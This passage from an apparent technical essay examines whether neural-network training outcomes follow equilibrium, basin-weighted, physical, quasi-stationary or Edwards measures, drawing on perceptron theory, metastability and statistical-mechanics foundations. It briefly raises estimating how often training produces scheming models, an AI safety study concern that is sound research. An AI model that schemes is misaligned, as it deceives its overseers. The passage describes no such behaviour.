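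For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they estimate a probability of one in 10 to the power of 360 million. The volume shrank as the model trained. They also trained an image classifier to do badly on held-out images while still fitting its training data. By the end of training, its volume was smaller than a normally trained classifier's, as the volume hypothesis predicts. But they concede it is unclear how close any estimate is to the true volume. The method can't detect a fivefold difference in probability if its errors span thousands of orders of magnitude.

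Scherlis and Belrose think training probably does not sample exactly from the posterior, because the two distributions can differ even within a single basin. Suppose the loss has curvature 4 in one direction and 1 in another, and the runs start equally spread in both. After one unit of time, gradient descent has shrunk the spread to e⁻⁴ of its original size in the first direction and e⁻¹ in the second, so the runs are about 20 times more spread out in the second. The Gibbs density would be only twice as wide in that direction, at any temperature. Scherlis and Belrose prefer a weaker hypothesis, that the probability of training ending in a given basin is roughly proportional to the initial probability of the low-loss region it contains.

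They also suggest testing this directly by estimating the volume of starting weights that lead to a given behaviour after training, instead of the volume of final weights that show it. This would measure the probability of the outcome under the protocol, whether or not it matches the posterior probability.

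## Can most solutions be ones that training never finds?

In small image classifiers, the volume of weights that compute a function predicts fairly well how often training finds that function. The binary perceptron, a one-layer network whose weights can only be +1 or −1, is the best-understood case where counting solutions does not predict which ones training finds. Almost all of its solutions are of a kind that broad classes of algorithms almost never find.

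### A network with three weights

A binary perceptron has N weights σ₁, …, σ_N. For an input pattern g = (g₁, …, g_N) it computes the score

(g₁σ₁ + … + g_Nσ_N) / √N

and classifies the pattern by the sign of the score. The training data are M patterns of random numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution, each with a label of +1 or −1. Multiplying every pattern by its label turns the task into making every score positive. A solution is therefore a choice of weights for which all M scores are at least zero. Researchers call α = M/N, the number of patterns per weight, the constraint density.

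With three weights and the single pattern (1, −1, −1), four of the eight possible weight vectors are solutions, meaning they give the pattern a positive score. Ignoring the factor 1/√N, (1, −1, −1) scores 3, while (1, 1, −1), (1, −1, 1) and (−1, −1, −1) each score 1. The first differs from each of the others in one weight, so we can get from any solution to any other by flipping one weight at a time without leaving the set of solutions.

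Adding the pattern (1, 1, 1) rules out (1, −1, −1) and (−1, −1, −1), which leaves (1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, 1). These solutions differ in two weights, and flipping either weight alone misclassifies a pattern, so both are isolated.

### Almost every solution is isolated

Each random pattern rules out half of all weight vectors, so the average number of solutions is 2^(N−M). With a million weights and 300,000 patterns, that is 2^700,000. (The average exaggerates the typical number. Solutions actually run out at about α = 0.833, a value that Krauth and Mézard predicted in 1989 and that mathematicians have only recently confirmed.)

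Krauth and Mézard's calculation also suggested that typical solutions lie in tiny clusters far from each other. Huang and Kabashima later predicted, more precisely, that a typical solution has no other solution near it. Perkins and Xu, and separately Abbe, Li and Sly, proved this for a symmetric version of the model, in which every score must lie between −κ and κ. Gong and Li (2026), in *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models*, proved it for the original model. For every positive α there is a fraction δ such that, with probability close to 1 when N is large, almost all solutions have no other solution within δN flips.

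A rough count shows why. If we flip k weights of a solution, with k much smaller than N, each pattern has a probability of about 0.64 √(k/N) of becoming misclassified. The chance that all M patterns stay correct is then about exp(−0.64 α √(kN)). Roughly exp(k ln(eN/k)) weight vectors are k flips away, which is too few to make another solution likely among them when k/N is small.

With a million weights and 300,000 patterns, a single flip misclassifies about 190 patterns on average. A given neighbour is therefore also a solution with a probability of about 10⁻⁸³, and there are only a million neighbours. By the same estimate, other solutions first appear about 500 flips away. "Isolated" thus means that the distance grows in proportion to N, but it may be only 0.05 per cent of the weights. (The estimate assumes that we fix the solution first and then draw patterns that it classifies correctly,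 which only approximates a typical solution of the original model.)

If the loss is the number of misclassified patterns, the Gibbs density at very low temperature gives every solution the same probability. A training run that reached equilibrium would therefore almost certainly end at an isolated solution.

It is hard to see how a local search could find an isolated solution. A program that flips weights one at a time to reduce the number of errors could be one flip away from a perfect solution and still have about 190 errors, with little sign of which of the million weights to flip. In several other random problems, such as colouring the nodes of a random graph, researchers associate the appearance of isolated or partly frozen solutions with the failure of known algorithms.

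### Why algorithms succeed anyway

Fast algorithms nevertheless find solutions when α is small enough. *The Exact Online Threshold for the Asymmetric Binary Perceptron* (Jo and Lee, 2026) gives an online algorithm, which chooses the weights one at a time and never revises them. The algorithm keeps a running score for every pattern and chooses each weight's sign to raise, on balance, the scores that are too low. It succeeds with probability close to 1 for every α below 0.327.

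In 2015, Baldassi and colleagues proposed an explanation. Their non-rigorous calculations suggested that rare regions densely packed with solutions exist alongside the isolated solutions, and that algorithms find these dense regions. In *Binary perceptron*, Abbe, Li and Sly (2021) proved part of this for low densities. They showed that a connected cluster of solutions stretches almost all the way across the space of weights, and that an algorithm based on repeated majority votes finds solutions in it. Gong and Li's theorem implies that this cluster is rare, because solutions with any close neighbour together make up a vanishing fraction of the total.

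Jo and Lee's algorithm can't end at an isolated solution when the number of weights, N, is large. Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026) show in *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions* that an isolated solution must classify at least one pattern only just correctly. Flipping weight i changes a pattern's score by 2|gᵢ|/√N, where gᵢ is the pattern's i-th entry, so if every score exceeded the largest such change, flipping any single weight would give another solution. With a million weights and 300,000 patterns, the largest change is about 0.014, while typical scores are about 1. Jo and Lee prove that their algorithm leaves every score above a positive number that doesn't depend on N. For large N, that number exceeds the largest change, so all the neighbours of the algorithm's output are also solutions.

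This argument doesn't cover algorithms that leave no slack, but two theorems cover many of them. Gong and colleagues consider stable algorithms, whose output moves only a little when the patterns change slightly and the seed stays the same. Suppose such an algorithm finds an isolated solution with probability S. After a slight change to the patterns, a small ball around the old output contains the new isolated solution and no other, again with probability of about S. Now split the ball into two suitable parts. Weight vectors in the ball are so similar that if one of them solves the new patterns, the others become more likely to do so. It follows that both parts contain a solution with a probability of at least 2S²/9. Since the ball can't contain exactly one solution and at least two,

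2S²/9 ≤ 1 − S

which gives S ≤ 0.842. That is a weak limit on its own, but Gong and colleagues also prove that a stable algorithm that almost always finds a solution almost never finds an isolated one.

Li and Schoenbach (2026) prove in *Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions* that an online algorithm's probability of finding an isolated solution goes to zero as N grows, at every density and even with unlimited computing time. Once the algorithm has fixed all but the last few weights, at most one choice of the remaining signs can produce an isolated solution, because two such solutions would be too close together. The algorithm would have to choose each of these signs correctly without knowing the inputs that belong to later weights.

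So most solutions can be ones that training never finds, at least for this model and these classes of algorithms. The uniform measure over solutions, which is the equilibrium measure at very low temperature, gives almost no probability to the solutions the algorithms find.

### Local entropy

We can change the measure to favour solutions in dense regions. The local entropy of a solution is the logarithm of the number of solutions within some distance d of it, counting itself, divided by N. A measure weighted by local entropy gives each solution a probability proportional to

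(number of solutions within distance d)^y

where a larger y favours crowded regions more strongly. With y = 0, this is the uniform measure.

In the three-weight example with only the first pattern, (1, −1, −1) has four solutions within one flip, and each of the others has two. The uniform measure gives (1, −1, −1) a probability of 25 per cent. With y = 3, it has a statistical weight of 64 and each of the others has 8, so its probability rises to 73 per cent.

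In large networks, the same change can reverse which kind of solution dominates. Suppose a fraction exp(−0.01N) of the solutions lie in dense regions and have exp(0.005N) solutions nearby, while the rest are isolated. The isolated solutions dominate by a factor of exp(0.005N) when y = 1, but the dense ones dominate by the same factor when y = 3.

According to *On the robustness of noisy solutions in non-convex neural networks* (2026), adding a bias towards high local entropy also helps message-passing algorithms find solutions. These algorithms repeatedly update an estimate of each weight's probable sign. But the definition of local entropy does not fix d or y, and a local-entropy measure can favour the right region without giving the probability that a particular algorithm ends at a particular solution in it.

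### The overlap gap property

Algorithms can still succeed when *almost all* solutions are isolated, because they can find the exceptions. The overlap gap property is a stronger condition that applies to every solution. The overlap of two weight vectors σ and τ is the sum of σᵢτᵢ over all N weights, divided by N. It is 1 if the vectors are identical and 0 if they differ in half their weights. A problem has the overlap gap property if no two solutions have an overlap in some intermediate range, say between 0.5 and 0.9.

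Such a gap defeats stable algorithms. Suppose that a stable algorithm reliably finds solutions, and that its outputs for two unrelated sets of patterns have an overlap below 0.5. Change the first set into the second in many tiny steps and run the algorithm after each one. The overlap with the original output starts at 1 and ends below 0.5, and it can't jump, so at some point it must lie between 0.5 and 0.9. If there is a gap, this is impossible. (The argument needs a version of the property that also covers pairs of solutions to different sets of patterns.)

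Gap conditions on larger sets of solutions give stronger limits than gaps between pairs. *Overlap Gap and Computational Thresholds in the Square Wave Perceptron* (2025) describes a version in which every group of m solutions must contain two that are either close together or far apart. This condition begins to hold at a lower density as m grows, so larger groups rule out stable algorithms over a wider range. In *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I*, Huang, Sellke and Sun (2026) use a version for branching trees of solutions to find exactly how well Lipschitz algorithms can do on a closely related optimization problem. The output of a Lipschitz algorithm changes at most in proportion to the change in the data, and this class includes many gradient-based methods.

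An overlap gap doesn't make a problem hard for every algorithm. *Ultrametric OGP* (2026) notes that the shortest-path problem can have one even though fast algorithms solve it. Overlap gaps and local entropy also give two geometric accounts of where algorithms fail, and these don't yet agree. For the symmetric perceptron, the paper notes that a significant difference remains between the limits from overlap gaps and the threshold that local-entropy calculations predict.

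### Where algorithms stop working

The table gives the highest densities for the original model with κ = 0, where every score must be at least zero. *Discrepancy Algorithms for the Binary Perceptron* (2024) introduced the method in the second row. The method in the fourth row comes from Zhang and Li (2026), *State Evolution and Universality of Iterated Linear Programs for the Binary Perceptron*.

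| Method or limit | Patterns per weight | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Majority votes (Kim and Roche, 1998) | 0.005 | Proof |
| One linear program, then a random walk | 0.1 | Proof |
| Best possible online algorithm | Between 0.327 and 0.367 | Computer-assisted proof |
| Repeated linear programs, then a random walk | 0.60 | Numerical evaluation of a theorem's condition |
| Message passing | About 0.74 | Experiments |
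| Solutions exist | About 0.833 | Computer-assisted proof |

Zhang and Li let each weight take any value between −1 and +1. They find the point that satisfies all the patterns and lies furthest in a random direction, fix the weights that have reached −1 or +1, and repeat with the remaining weights. The method is not online, because it uses all the data before fixing any weight. It isn't Lipschitz either, because a tiny change in the patterns can make the furthest point jump to a different corner of the allowed region.

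The proven limit for one class of algorithms can therefore be well below the density another class reaches. No online algorithm reliably succeeds above 0.367, yet message passing works in experiments at twice that density. The evidence is also changing quickly, since until 2026 no fast algorithm had been proven to work above a density of 0.1.

### How far the lesson carries

Isolation in the perceptron depends on its discrete weights. If the weight vector can be any point on a sphere, each pattern still confines it to a half-space, but the solutions for κ = 0 form a single connected region. A tiny change in the weights changes every score only slightly, so a solution whose scores are all strictly positive always has others around it. Deep networks also have continuous weights, and over-parameterized ones have many flat directions, so isolated solutions are unlikely to be a problem for them.

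The results on algorithms depend less on the weights being discrete. Huang and colleagues' theorem also covers weights on a sphere. *Replica Symmetry Breaking and Algorithmic Thresholds in Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026) describes the same strategy of finding the best algorithm in a class and then a matching barrier. It applies this strategy to multi-index models, in which the label depends on a few weighted sums of the inputs. These models are still much simpler than deep networks.

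Instability may be a bigger obstacle to extending the theorems. Kwok and colleagues found that changing one weight at the start of training can send an image classifier to a different region of weight space. If slightly changing the data has a similar effect, deep-network training isn't stable in the sense the theorems require. The proven limits might then not apply, although this doesn't mean that training would find typical solutions.

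The perceptron's data are also pure noise, so there is no rule to learn, and solutions don't differ on new inputs in any way that would matter to a user. The theorems show that algorithms are more likely to find some solutions than others, but not that this affects anything we would care about in a trained model.

In a deep network, the same effect would have to be defined in terms of behaviour. It would occur if one kind of behaviour accounted for nearly all of the Bayesian posterior probability but training almost never produced it.

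Mingard and colleagues' experiment with partly random labels gives a mild example, in which training favoured the functions missing from the posterior sample by a factor of about a hundred or more. In the perceptron, this factor grows without limit as the network gets larger. Nobody has shown such growth in deep networks, and checking for it would require sampling the posterior at several network sizes, which is already difficult for small classifiers.

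The perceptron is stronger evidence against some uses of volume than others. The *total* number of solutions of a kind can be a very poor guide to what algorithms find. The number of solutions *near* a given one is a much better guide, at least to which region the algorithms reach. For a continuous network, the nearest equivalent of this local count is the volume of low-loss weights around a trained model, which is close to what Scherlis and Belrose tried to estimate. Training could rarely find a kind of model whose total volume is enormous if that volume is spread across a vast number of small, scattered regions.

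## What describes the outcomes if not an equilibrium measure?

Deep networks don't seem to equilibrate across basins, so a description of their outcomes has to retain some information about how the runs began. Physicists and mathematicians have several measures for such systems, and the measures differ in how much of this information they retain.

### The outcome distribution

The most direct description comes from repeating the protocol with fresh seeds. Let F_T(w₀, ξ) be the final weights of a run of T steps that starts at w₀, where ξ stands for everything random during the run. Kwok and colleagues define training in this way, and their ξ includes the choice of batches, the random distortions of the images and the small errors that hardware introduces. The outcome distribution gives a set of models M the probability

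P_T(M) = Pr[F_T(w₀, ξ) ∈ M]

with w₀ and ξ both drawn at random as the protocol prescribes.

This distribution always exists, because it requires no assumptions about the landscape or the noise. Each run a developer launches is a sample from it. But it has no general formula, and it applies to only one protocol and one value of T.

Outcomes can depend strongly on T. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) trains a network on only 25 examples. The network stays in one phase for about 1,500 passes over the data, then escapes to another, and its error on new examples falls sharply. If escape times across seeds followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 1,500 passes, 72 per cent of runs would still be in the first phase after 500 passes, and 14 per cent after 3,000.

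The outcome distribution can also agree with equilibrium by accident. In the two-well toy landscape, starting weights centred on 0.5 and on −0.5 lead to opposite splits. A developer who used each initialization for half of the runs would get a 50–50 split, the same as at equilibrium, even though no run crossed the hump.

### Equilibrium inside each basin

Palmer's approach treats each basin as if it were in equilibrium and takes only the basins' shares from the protocol. As a formula, the average of a quantity O over many runs is

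⟨O⟩ = Σ q_b ⟨O⟩_b

where ⟨O⟩_b is the equilibrium average inside basin b and q_b is the share of runs that the basin captures. *Restricted equilibrium ensembles* (2010) uses the same formula for a model glass, with q_b as the probability that a given history of preparation freezes the system into sector b.

*Spin-Glass Theory for Pedestrians* explains that the Gibbs measure, which describes full equilibrium, is also a weighted sum over separate states when ergodicity is broken. The weight of basin b is Z_b/Z, where Z_b is the integral of exp(−L/T) over that basin. Unlike q_b, this weight doesn't depend on the initialization distribution.

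In the earlier example with two basins, basin A captured 70 per cent of the runs but would hold only 10 per cent at equilibrium. Suppose that 5 per cent of the models in A and 50 per cent of those in B have some trait. Weighting these rates by the captured shares implies that 18.5 per cent of runs produce the trait, while weighting them by the equilibrium shares implies 45.5 per cent.

In *Metastability and time scales for parabolic equations with drift 1* (2023), Landim, Lee and Seo prove when this description is accurate for descent with weak noise of constant strength in a landscape with finitely many minima. They find a critical time scale that grows without limit as the noise goes to zero. On much shorter time scales, runs settle but don't move between minima, so the share of runs at each minimum equals the share that started in its basin. On the critical time scale, runs begin to jump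 between minima at random, with probabilities that depend only on their current minimum. A companion paper finds the later time scales, on which runs jump between groups of minima.

Suppose that three basins, A, B and C, capture 50, 20 and 30 per cent of the starts. Let the barrier between A and B be 10 times the temperature and the barrier around C 20 times. If we ignore the factors in front of the exponentials, the typical times to cross these barriers are about 22,000 and 490 million units. After a million units, A and B will have mixed, but not with C. If equilibrium favours B over A by six to one, the shares will be 10, 60 and 30 per cent. The split between A and B then comes from equilibrium within the merged basin, while C's share still comes from the initialization.

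The theorem doesn't cover over-parameterized networks, where the points of lowest loss form continuous valleys. The noise in SGD also makes the local part more complicated than a Gibbs density. In the diagonal linear networks of Ziyin and colleagues, when each subnetwork multiplies two weights, the long-run distribution changes abruptly at a critical ratio of learning rate to batch size. This ratio equals the mean of xy divided by the variance of xy, where x is the input and y the target. Above it, the only stationary distribution is one in which the network outputs zero for every input, so a modest change in the learning rate can change the local measure completely.

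Estimating the share of runs that each region captures takes many runs, but they might not all have to be complete. After about 3 per cent of training, noise no longer affects which region ResNet-20 reaches, so a hundred runs of that length would take about as much compute as three full ones. However, a developer would have to tell from partly trained weights which region a run was heading for, and the branching test can't do that because it compares finished networks.

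### Physical measures

Dynamical systems theory uses physical measures to describe runs that never settle at a point. Training without random batches applies the same update rule to the weights at every step. The basin of a measure μ is then the set of starting weights from which the average of any continuous quantity over the steps of a run converges to its average under μ. According to *SRB measures and Young towers for surface diffeomorphisms* (2019), μ is a physical measure if its basin has positive volume. The simplest example is a point mass at an attracting fixed point. The toy landscape without noise has two of these, at −1 and +1.

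In chaotic systems, many physical measures are Sinai–Ruelle–Bowen (SRB) measures, which have a smooth density along the directions in which nearby trajectories separate. The two concepts aren't identical, and *SRB measures for C∞ surface diffeomorphisms* (2021) mentions a physical measure that is neither an SRB measure nor concentrated on an attracting fixed point or cycle. The best-understood systems are uniformly hyperbolic, where nearby trajectories separate or approach each other at definite exponential rates. These systems have finitely many physical measures, and almost every starting point lies in the basin of one of them.

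Such a measure does not depend on the details of the start. *Learning the climate of dynamical systems with state-space systems* (2025) explains that, for a well-behaved chaotic attractor, any starting distribution with a density near the attractor evolves towards the same measure. The four-weight network of Ly and Gong has a chaotic attractor on which the gap between two nearby runs doubles about every six steps. Nobody could predict the exact weights of such a run for long, but its long-run averages may be the same from almost every start that leads to that attractor.

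When the dynamics have several attractors, they have several physical measures. The basin a run starts in determines which measure it follows, so each measure's weight is the probability that the initialization distribution assigns to its basin. The dynamics alone don't determine these weights, and we can't estimate them from a single run, however long, because it follows only one of the measures.

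Some training problems have no physical measure. In the linear model with two weights and one example, gradient descent never changes the difference w₁ − w₂, so it reaches each perfect fit only from starting points with the same difference. These points form a line, which has zero area, so no measure has a basin of positive area. The same problem can arise when a network has a continuous valley of solutions and nothing moves the weights along it.

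Physical measures also describe averages over the steps of a run, not its final weights. If a run ends up alternating between two points, its long-run average counts each point equally, but the final model depends on whether the number of steps is odd or even. Chaotic motion can remove this dependence by mixing the runs together. A learning-rate schedule also changes the update rule during the run, and a measure that is stationary under one rule may not be stationary under the next.

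*On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* tests whether long-run averages depend on the starting point by following four VGG16 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with a constant learning rate of 0.01. The weights moved through visibly different regions, but test accuracy settled to the same distribution in all four runs. This fits the idea that a network's function can stop depending on the starting point even when its weights still do, but accuracy is a coarse measure and four runs could easily miss an uncommon attractor. The paper also suggests that a higher learning rate may remove the dependence on the starting point by causing more transitions between basins.

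### Conditioning on not having escaped

A quasi-stationary distribution describes the runs that noise hasn't yet pushed out of their basin. Suppose we draw the starting points of many runs from a distribution ν on a region S and discard each run when it leaves S. If the remaining runs follow ν at every later time, ν is quasi-stationary for S.

*Jump Markov models and transition state theory* (Di Gesù, Lelièvre and colleagues, 2016) reviews the properties of the quasi-stationary distribution for Langevin dynamics in a bounded region with a smooth boundary. There is exactly one such distribution, and the surviving runs approach it from any starting point inside the region. Two rates, λ₁ < λ₂, determine the timing. The distribution of surviving runs stops depending on where they started after about 1/(λ₂ − λ₁), and runs that have reached the quasi-stationary distribution leave after 1/λ₁ on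 average. Their exit times are exponentially distributed and independent of where they cross the boundary, which is why the two-basin example could use a constant chance of leaving per step.

The description is useful when a run's starting position stops affecting where it is long before the run leaves the well. In the right-hand well of the toy landscape at T = 0.05, the average exit time is more than a billion times the forgetting time, so the starting position stops mattering before escape in almost every run.

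A quasi-stationary distribution differs from the equilibrium measure restricted to the region, as *Sharp asymptotics of the first exit point density* (2017) points out. For a weight that diffuses along a flat stretch of length 1 and escapes when it reaches either end, the restricted equilibrium measure is uniform, so it puts 20 per cent of the probability within 0.1 of an end. The quasi-stationary density is (π/2) sin(πx), which puts only 4.9 per cent there, because runs that get near an end are likely to have left already. The exit time in this example is only three times the forgetting time. In a deep well, where that ratio is much larger, the two measures differ noticeably only near the rim.

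*Two mathematical tools to analyze metastable stochastic processes* (2012) describes a way to estimate the distribution. A program runs many copies of the system with independent noise. Whenever a copy leaves the region, the program deletes it and duplicates one of the remaining copies. Applying this to a network requires a test of whether a run has left its region, and that test is easy to define using accuracy but hard to define using basins.

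Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2025) ran such a test on the accuracy of neural networks in *First-Passage Approach to Optimizing Perturbations for Improved Training of Machine Learning Models*. They trained 1,000 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 from random starts and counted a run as having escaped when its test accuracy reached a target. With a target of 72 per cent, the distribution of accuracies among the remaining runs settled into a fixed shape after 28 passes over the data, while the number of remaining runs kept falling. With a target of 75 per cent, which no run reached in 100 passes, the shape settled after 17 passes.

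This is only indirect evidence about the weights, because a thousand runs are far too few to estimate a distribution over millions of weights. The distribution of accuracies would also have a fixed shape if every network kept its own accuracy forever, even though each run would still depend on its initialization. The networks can't all have been frozen, because some kept reaching the 72 per cent target. But the experiment didn't compare different initialization distributions, which would be the clearest test of whether that dependence disappears.

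Meir and colleagues also tested a prediction about interrupted runs. They took networks that hadn't reached the target, shrank their weights to 40 per cent of their size and added a little random noise. If the runs were in a quasi-stationary state, the average time from the interruption to the target shouldn't depend on when the interruption came. Over a wide range of interruption times, the average was about three passes. When they instead redrew the smallest 30 per cent of the weights at random, it was about five.

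The prediction applies only after the distribution has settled, but it also held for much earlier interruptions. The interruption itself may therefore erase most of the differences between networks. If so, the result would provide little evidence about whether the networks had reached a quasi-stationary state.

### Equal weight on all stuck states

The physicist Sam Edwards faced a similar problem with sand and powders. Heat doesn't move grains of sand, so they stay where they jam instead of passing through the other possible arrangements. In the late 1980s, he and Oakeshott proposed giving each of the Ω jammed packings of the same grains in the same volume the same probability, 1/Ω. These probabilities don't depend on how the grains were first arranged or on the protocol that packed them, so one could predict a powder's properties by counting packings.

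Early evidence from simulations was encouraging. *Edwards' measures* compares the proposal with the slow motion of two simple models far from equilibrium. Averages over all blocked states, weighted equally, matched the averages along the motion, while the equilibrium measure gave different results. According to the paper, however, this agreement "does not follow from any known principle".

Testing equal weights directly is difficult because there are so many packings. Martiniani, Schrenk and colleagues (2016) did so for 64 disks with hard cores and soft shells in *Numerical test of the Edwards conjecture*. They started from random arrangements, inflated the disks and minimized the energy until the disks jammed. This protocol finds each packing with a probability proportional to the volume of its basin, so they tested equal weights by checking whether all the basins have the same volume.

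To test whether all packings are equally likely, the team compared two entropies: ln Ω, which counts every packing equally, and −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of finding packing i. The second is smaller unless all the probabilities are equal. With two packings and probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the values are 0.69 and 0.61. At high density, the basins had very different volumes and the entropies differed. The difference shrank as the density fell, and it vanished when the disks filled about 82 per cent of the area. From simulations of different sizes, the team estimated that very large systems reach equal probability at about 84 per cent, which is also where packings stop being rigid.

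Edwards' measure is therefore a special case of weighting each packing by the share of starting points that lead to it, and in this system it holds at only one density. That density matters in practice because real grains barely compress and usually jam close to it. Martiniani and colleagues also found that packings with the same density and pressure had similar basin volumes at every density they studied, so the hypothesis is more robust when it fixes pressure as well as density.

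Other ways of preparing a packing give different results. *Edwards Statistical Mechanics for Jammed Granular Matter* (2016) describes a linear programming protocol that produces packings that would be extremely rare if all packings were equally likely. *Devising a protocol-related statistical mechanics framework for granular materials* (2015) compares two ways of choosing glassy states and finds they lead to different physics, which suggests the right measure depends on the protocol.

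Equal weighting can also fail for the parts of a system even when it works for the whole. In *Interacting jammed granular systems*, Lévay, Fischer and colleagues (2020) studied spheres packed in a narrow container and then coupled two packings with different properties. Edwards' theory described the result only when they treated both packings as one system, because the forces in one constrain the other.

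The closest test on a neural network uses the binary perceptron, where assigning equal probability to all solutions fails badly. For networks with continuous weights, *Visualising Basins of Attraction for the Cross-Entropy and the Squared Error* (2019) counts local minima, where training can get stuck, in very small networks that learn exclusive-or, a function that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The number of minima grew with the size of the hidden layer, but a count doesn't show how often training reaches each one. Large networks have continuous valleys instead of separate minima, so "equal probability" has no meaning until someone chooses how to measure a valley's size.

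### How well supported each description is

The table compares the five descriptions. "Unique" means that there is only one such measure for a given protocol.

| Measure | What it keeps of the start | When it is unique | Evidence from neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome distribution | The whole initialization distribution | Always, for a fixed run length | Every set of repeated runs samples it |
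| Basin-weighted equilibrium | The share of runs in each basin | When each basin has one local equilibrium | Separate local equilibria in tiny image classifiers |
| Physical measure | The basin that contains the start | When there is only one attractor | Similar accuracy in four VGG16 runs |
| Quasi-stationary distribution | Only the region, once survivors have forgotten the rest | For one bounded region, with noise in every direction | Accuracies of 1,000 ResNet-18 runs |
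| Edwards' measure | Nothing | When stuck states are finite in number | Fails for perceptron solutions, no direct test in deep networks |

Descriptions that keep less information about the start of a run would be more useful, because a developer could work them out without repeating the whole protocol many times. But they need stronger assumptions, which experiments have checked only in small networks and mostly by measuring accuracy. For a large network, the outcome distribution is the only description we can rely on without such assumptions.

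### How many runs it takes

If an outcome has probability p, the chance of not seeing it in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once, this must be no more than 0.05, which gives

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

when p is small. An outcome with a probability of 1 per cent requires 299 runs, and one with a probability of one in a million requires about three million.

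Measuring an outcome's probability, p, also takes many more runs than seeing the outcome once. If it appears once in 300 runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for p is about 0.01 to 1.8 per cent. Reducing the standard error to a fifth of p takes about 25/p runs, or roughly 2,500 if p is 1 per cent.

Researchers can do this with small networks. Mingard and colleagues did a million runs, which would probably include any given outcome with a probability above three in a million. Meir and colleagues did a thousand, so the threshold for their runs is about three in a thousand.

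Developers usually do the largest pretraining runs only once. If such a run occupied all of a developer's computers for a month, 299 runs would take about 25 years. If an outcome doesn't occur in a single run, we can only conclude, with 95 per cent confidence, that its probability is no higher than 95 per cent.

Repeating only the fine-tuning takes less compute, but it leaves out the effect of the pretraining seed. Suppose one pretraining seed in ten leads to a trait that every fine-tuned version inherits, and the trait never appears otherwise. Then a thousand fine-tuning runs from one pretrained model would either all show the trait or all lack it.

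Chemists have more efficient ways to study rare events. One is adaptive multilevel splitting, which Di Gesù and colleagues mention and which can in principle be adapted to training. At each stage, it stops the runs that have made the least progress towards the rare outcome and copies the others. If one run in ten passes each of six stages, the outcome has a probability of one in a million. With 1,000 runs per stage, the method could estimate this probability from about 6,000 partial runs instead of millions of complete ones.

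The method needs a quantity that measures how close a partly trained network is to the outcome. It is unclear what that quantity would be for scheming. The copies must also be made while they can still reach different solutions, which in image classifiers means early in training.

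## Is any such measure privileged?

A measure is privileged if there is a principled reason to use it rather than any other. A famous candidate from physics is the microcanonical measure. For an isolated gas in a box, it gives equal probability to equal volumes of states with the same energy, where a state lists the position and momentum of every molecule. Its predictions are extremely accurate, and the traditional explanation is that gases are ergodic. Training has no measure with the same standing, because some steps of this explanation fail for it.

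### The ergodic argument

Van Lith (2001), in *Ergodic Theory, Interpretations of Probability and the Foundations of Statistical Mechanics*, sets out the traditional argument, which needs four premises:

1. The motion of the molecules preserves volume. A cloud of possible states changes shape but always fills the same volume, so the microcanonical measure is stationary.
2. For almost every starting state, the fraction of time the gas spends in a region of states settles to a limit. Birkhoff proved this in 1931.
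3. The gas is ergodic, which makes that limit equal to the region's microcanonical probability.
4. A measurement lasts so long compared with molecular motion that it gives a long-run average.

It follows that measured values equal microcanonical averages. But "almost every" in Birkhoff's theorem means all states except a set with zero volume. Ignoring that set assumes that zero volume implies zero probability, which is part of what the argument was supposed to establish.

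Many systems also aren't ergodic, yet the microcanonical measure works for some of them. Earman and Rédei argued in 1996, and van Lith agrees, that whatever explains this success should also explain the measure's success for ergodic systems, so ergodicity isn't needed in the explanation. Defenders of the ergodic approach reply that a weaker condition is enough. According to *Explaining Thermodynamic-Like Behaviour In Terms of Epsilon-Ergodicity* (2013), gases behave as thermodynamics predicts if they are ergodic except in a small region of states, and there is evidence that the relevant systems meet this condition.

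Time is a more serious problem. Myrvold (2014), in *Probabilities in Statistical Mechanics*, repeats an objection by Sklar: if every measurement gave a long-run average, it would give the equilibrium value, and nobody could observe a gas approaching equilibrium. Laboratories routinely make such observations.

In 1980, Malament and Zabell proposed an argument from ergodicity that doesn't use time averages. They relied on theorems showing that in a large system, a measurable quantity has nearly the same value in nearly all states, where the microcanonical measure defines "nearly all". They argued that this measure gives the actual probabilities because, in an ergodic system, it is the only stationary measure that gives zero probability to every set with zero volume.

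Leeds objected in 1989 that this argument would also apply to a gas that has not yet reached equilibrium. The microcanonical measure is stationary and the motion is reversible, so if the measure describes the gas now, it must also have described the gas before equilibrium. Van Lith suggests requiring only that the averages of certain quantities stay within narrow limits. That allows a gas to approach equilibrium, but many measures are approximately stationary in this sense, so the microcanonical measure is no longer unique. Van Lith thinks a version by Vranas, which tolerates small departures from both ergodicity and stationarity, may avoid the problem.

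### Why training is a harder case

Leeds's objection doesn't apply to noisy training, which isn't reversible. Langevin dynamics can bring very different starting distributions to the same equilibrium. The other difficulties get worse when training is noisy.

Gradient descent doesn't preserve volume. In a bowl with curvatures 4 and 1, it shrinks a cloud of runs to e⁻⁵, or 0.7 per cent, of its original volume in one unit of time. Physicists measure volume in positions and momenta because the dynamics they study preserve it, but that reason doesn't apply to training. Myrvold notes that a distribution uniform in those variables need not be uniform in others, and the same is true of weights. If a weight w is uniform between 0 and 1, it is below 0.5 half the time. If the program instead stores u, with w = u², and u is uniform between 0 and 1, w is below 0.5 in 71 per cent of cases. Training preserves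 volume in neither variable, so we can't use conservation of volume to choose between them.

The time objection is also stronger here. Developers keep only a run's final weights, so even a long-run average would be the wrong quantity, and the run may be far too short to produce one.

Errors in the measure matter less in physics than in training. For a physical system at a fixed temperature, the energy typically varies by about 1/√N of its average, where N is the number of molecules. With 10²³ molecules, this is about three parts in a trillion, which means that many measures that are wrong in detail would still predict the right energy. Average loss may behave similarly in a large network. But if 30 per cent of runs produce a model with some trait, each model either has the trait or lacks it, and adding more weights doesn't average out this variation.

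We can't avoid the problem by using no measure. *Probability in Deterministic Physics* (2009) argues that any theory that can generate expectations in a realistic setting includes a measure over states. If equilibrium doesn't supply one for training, we have to get it from somewhere else.

### Initialization as a chance process

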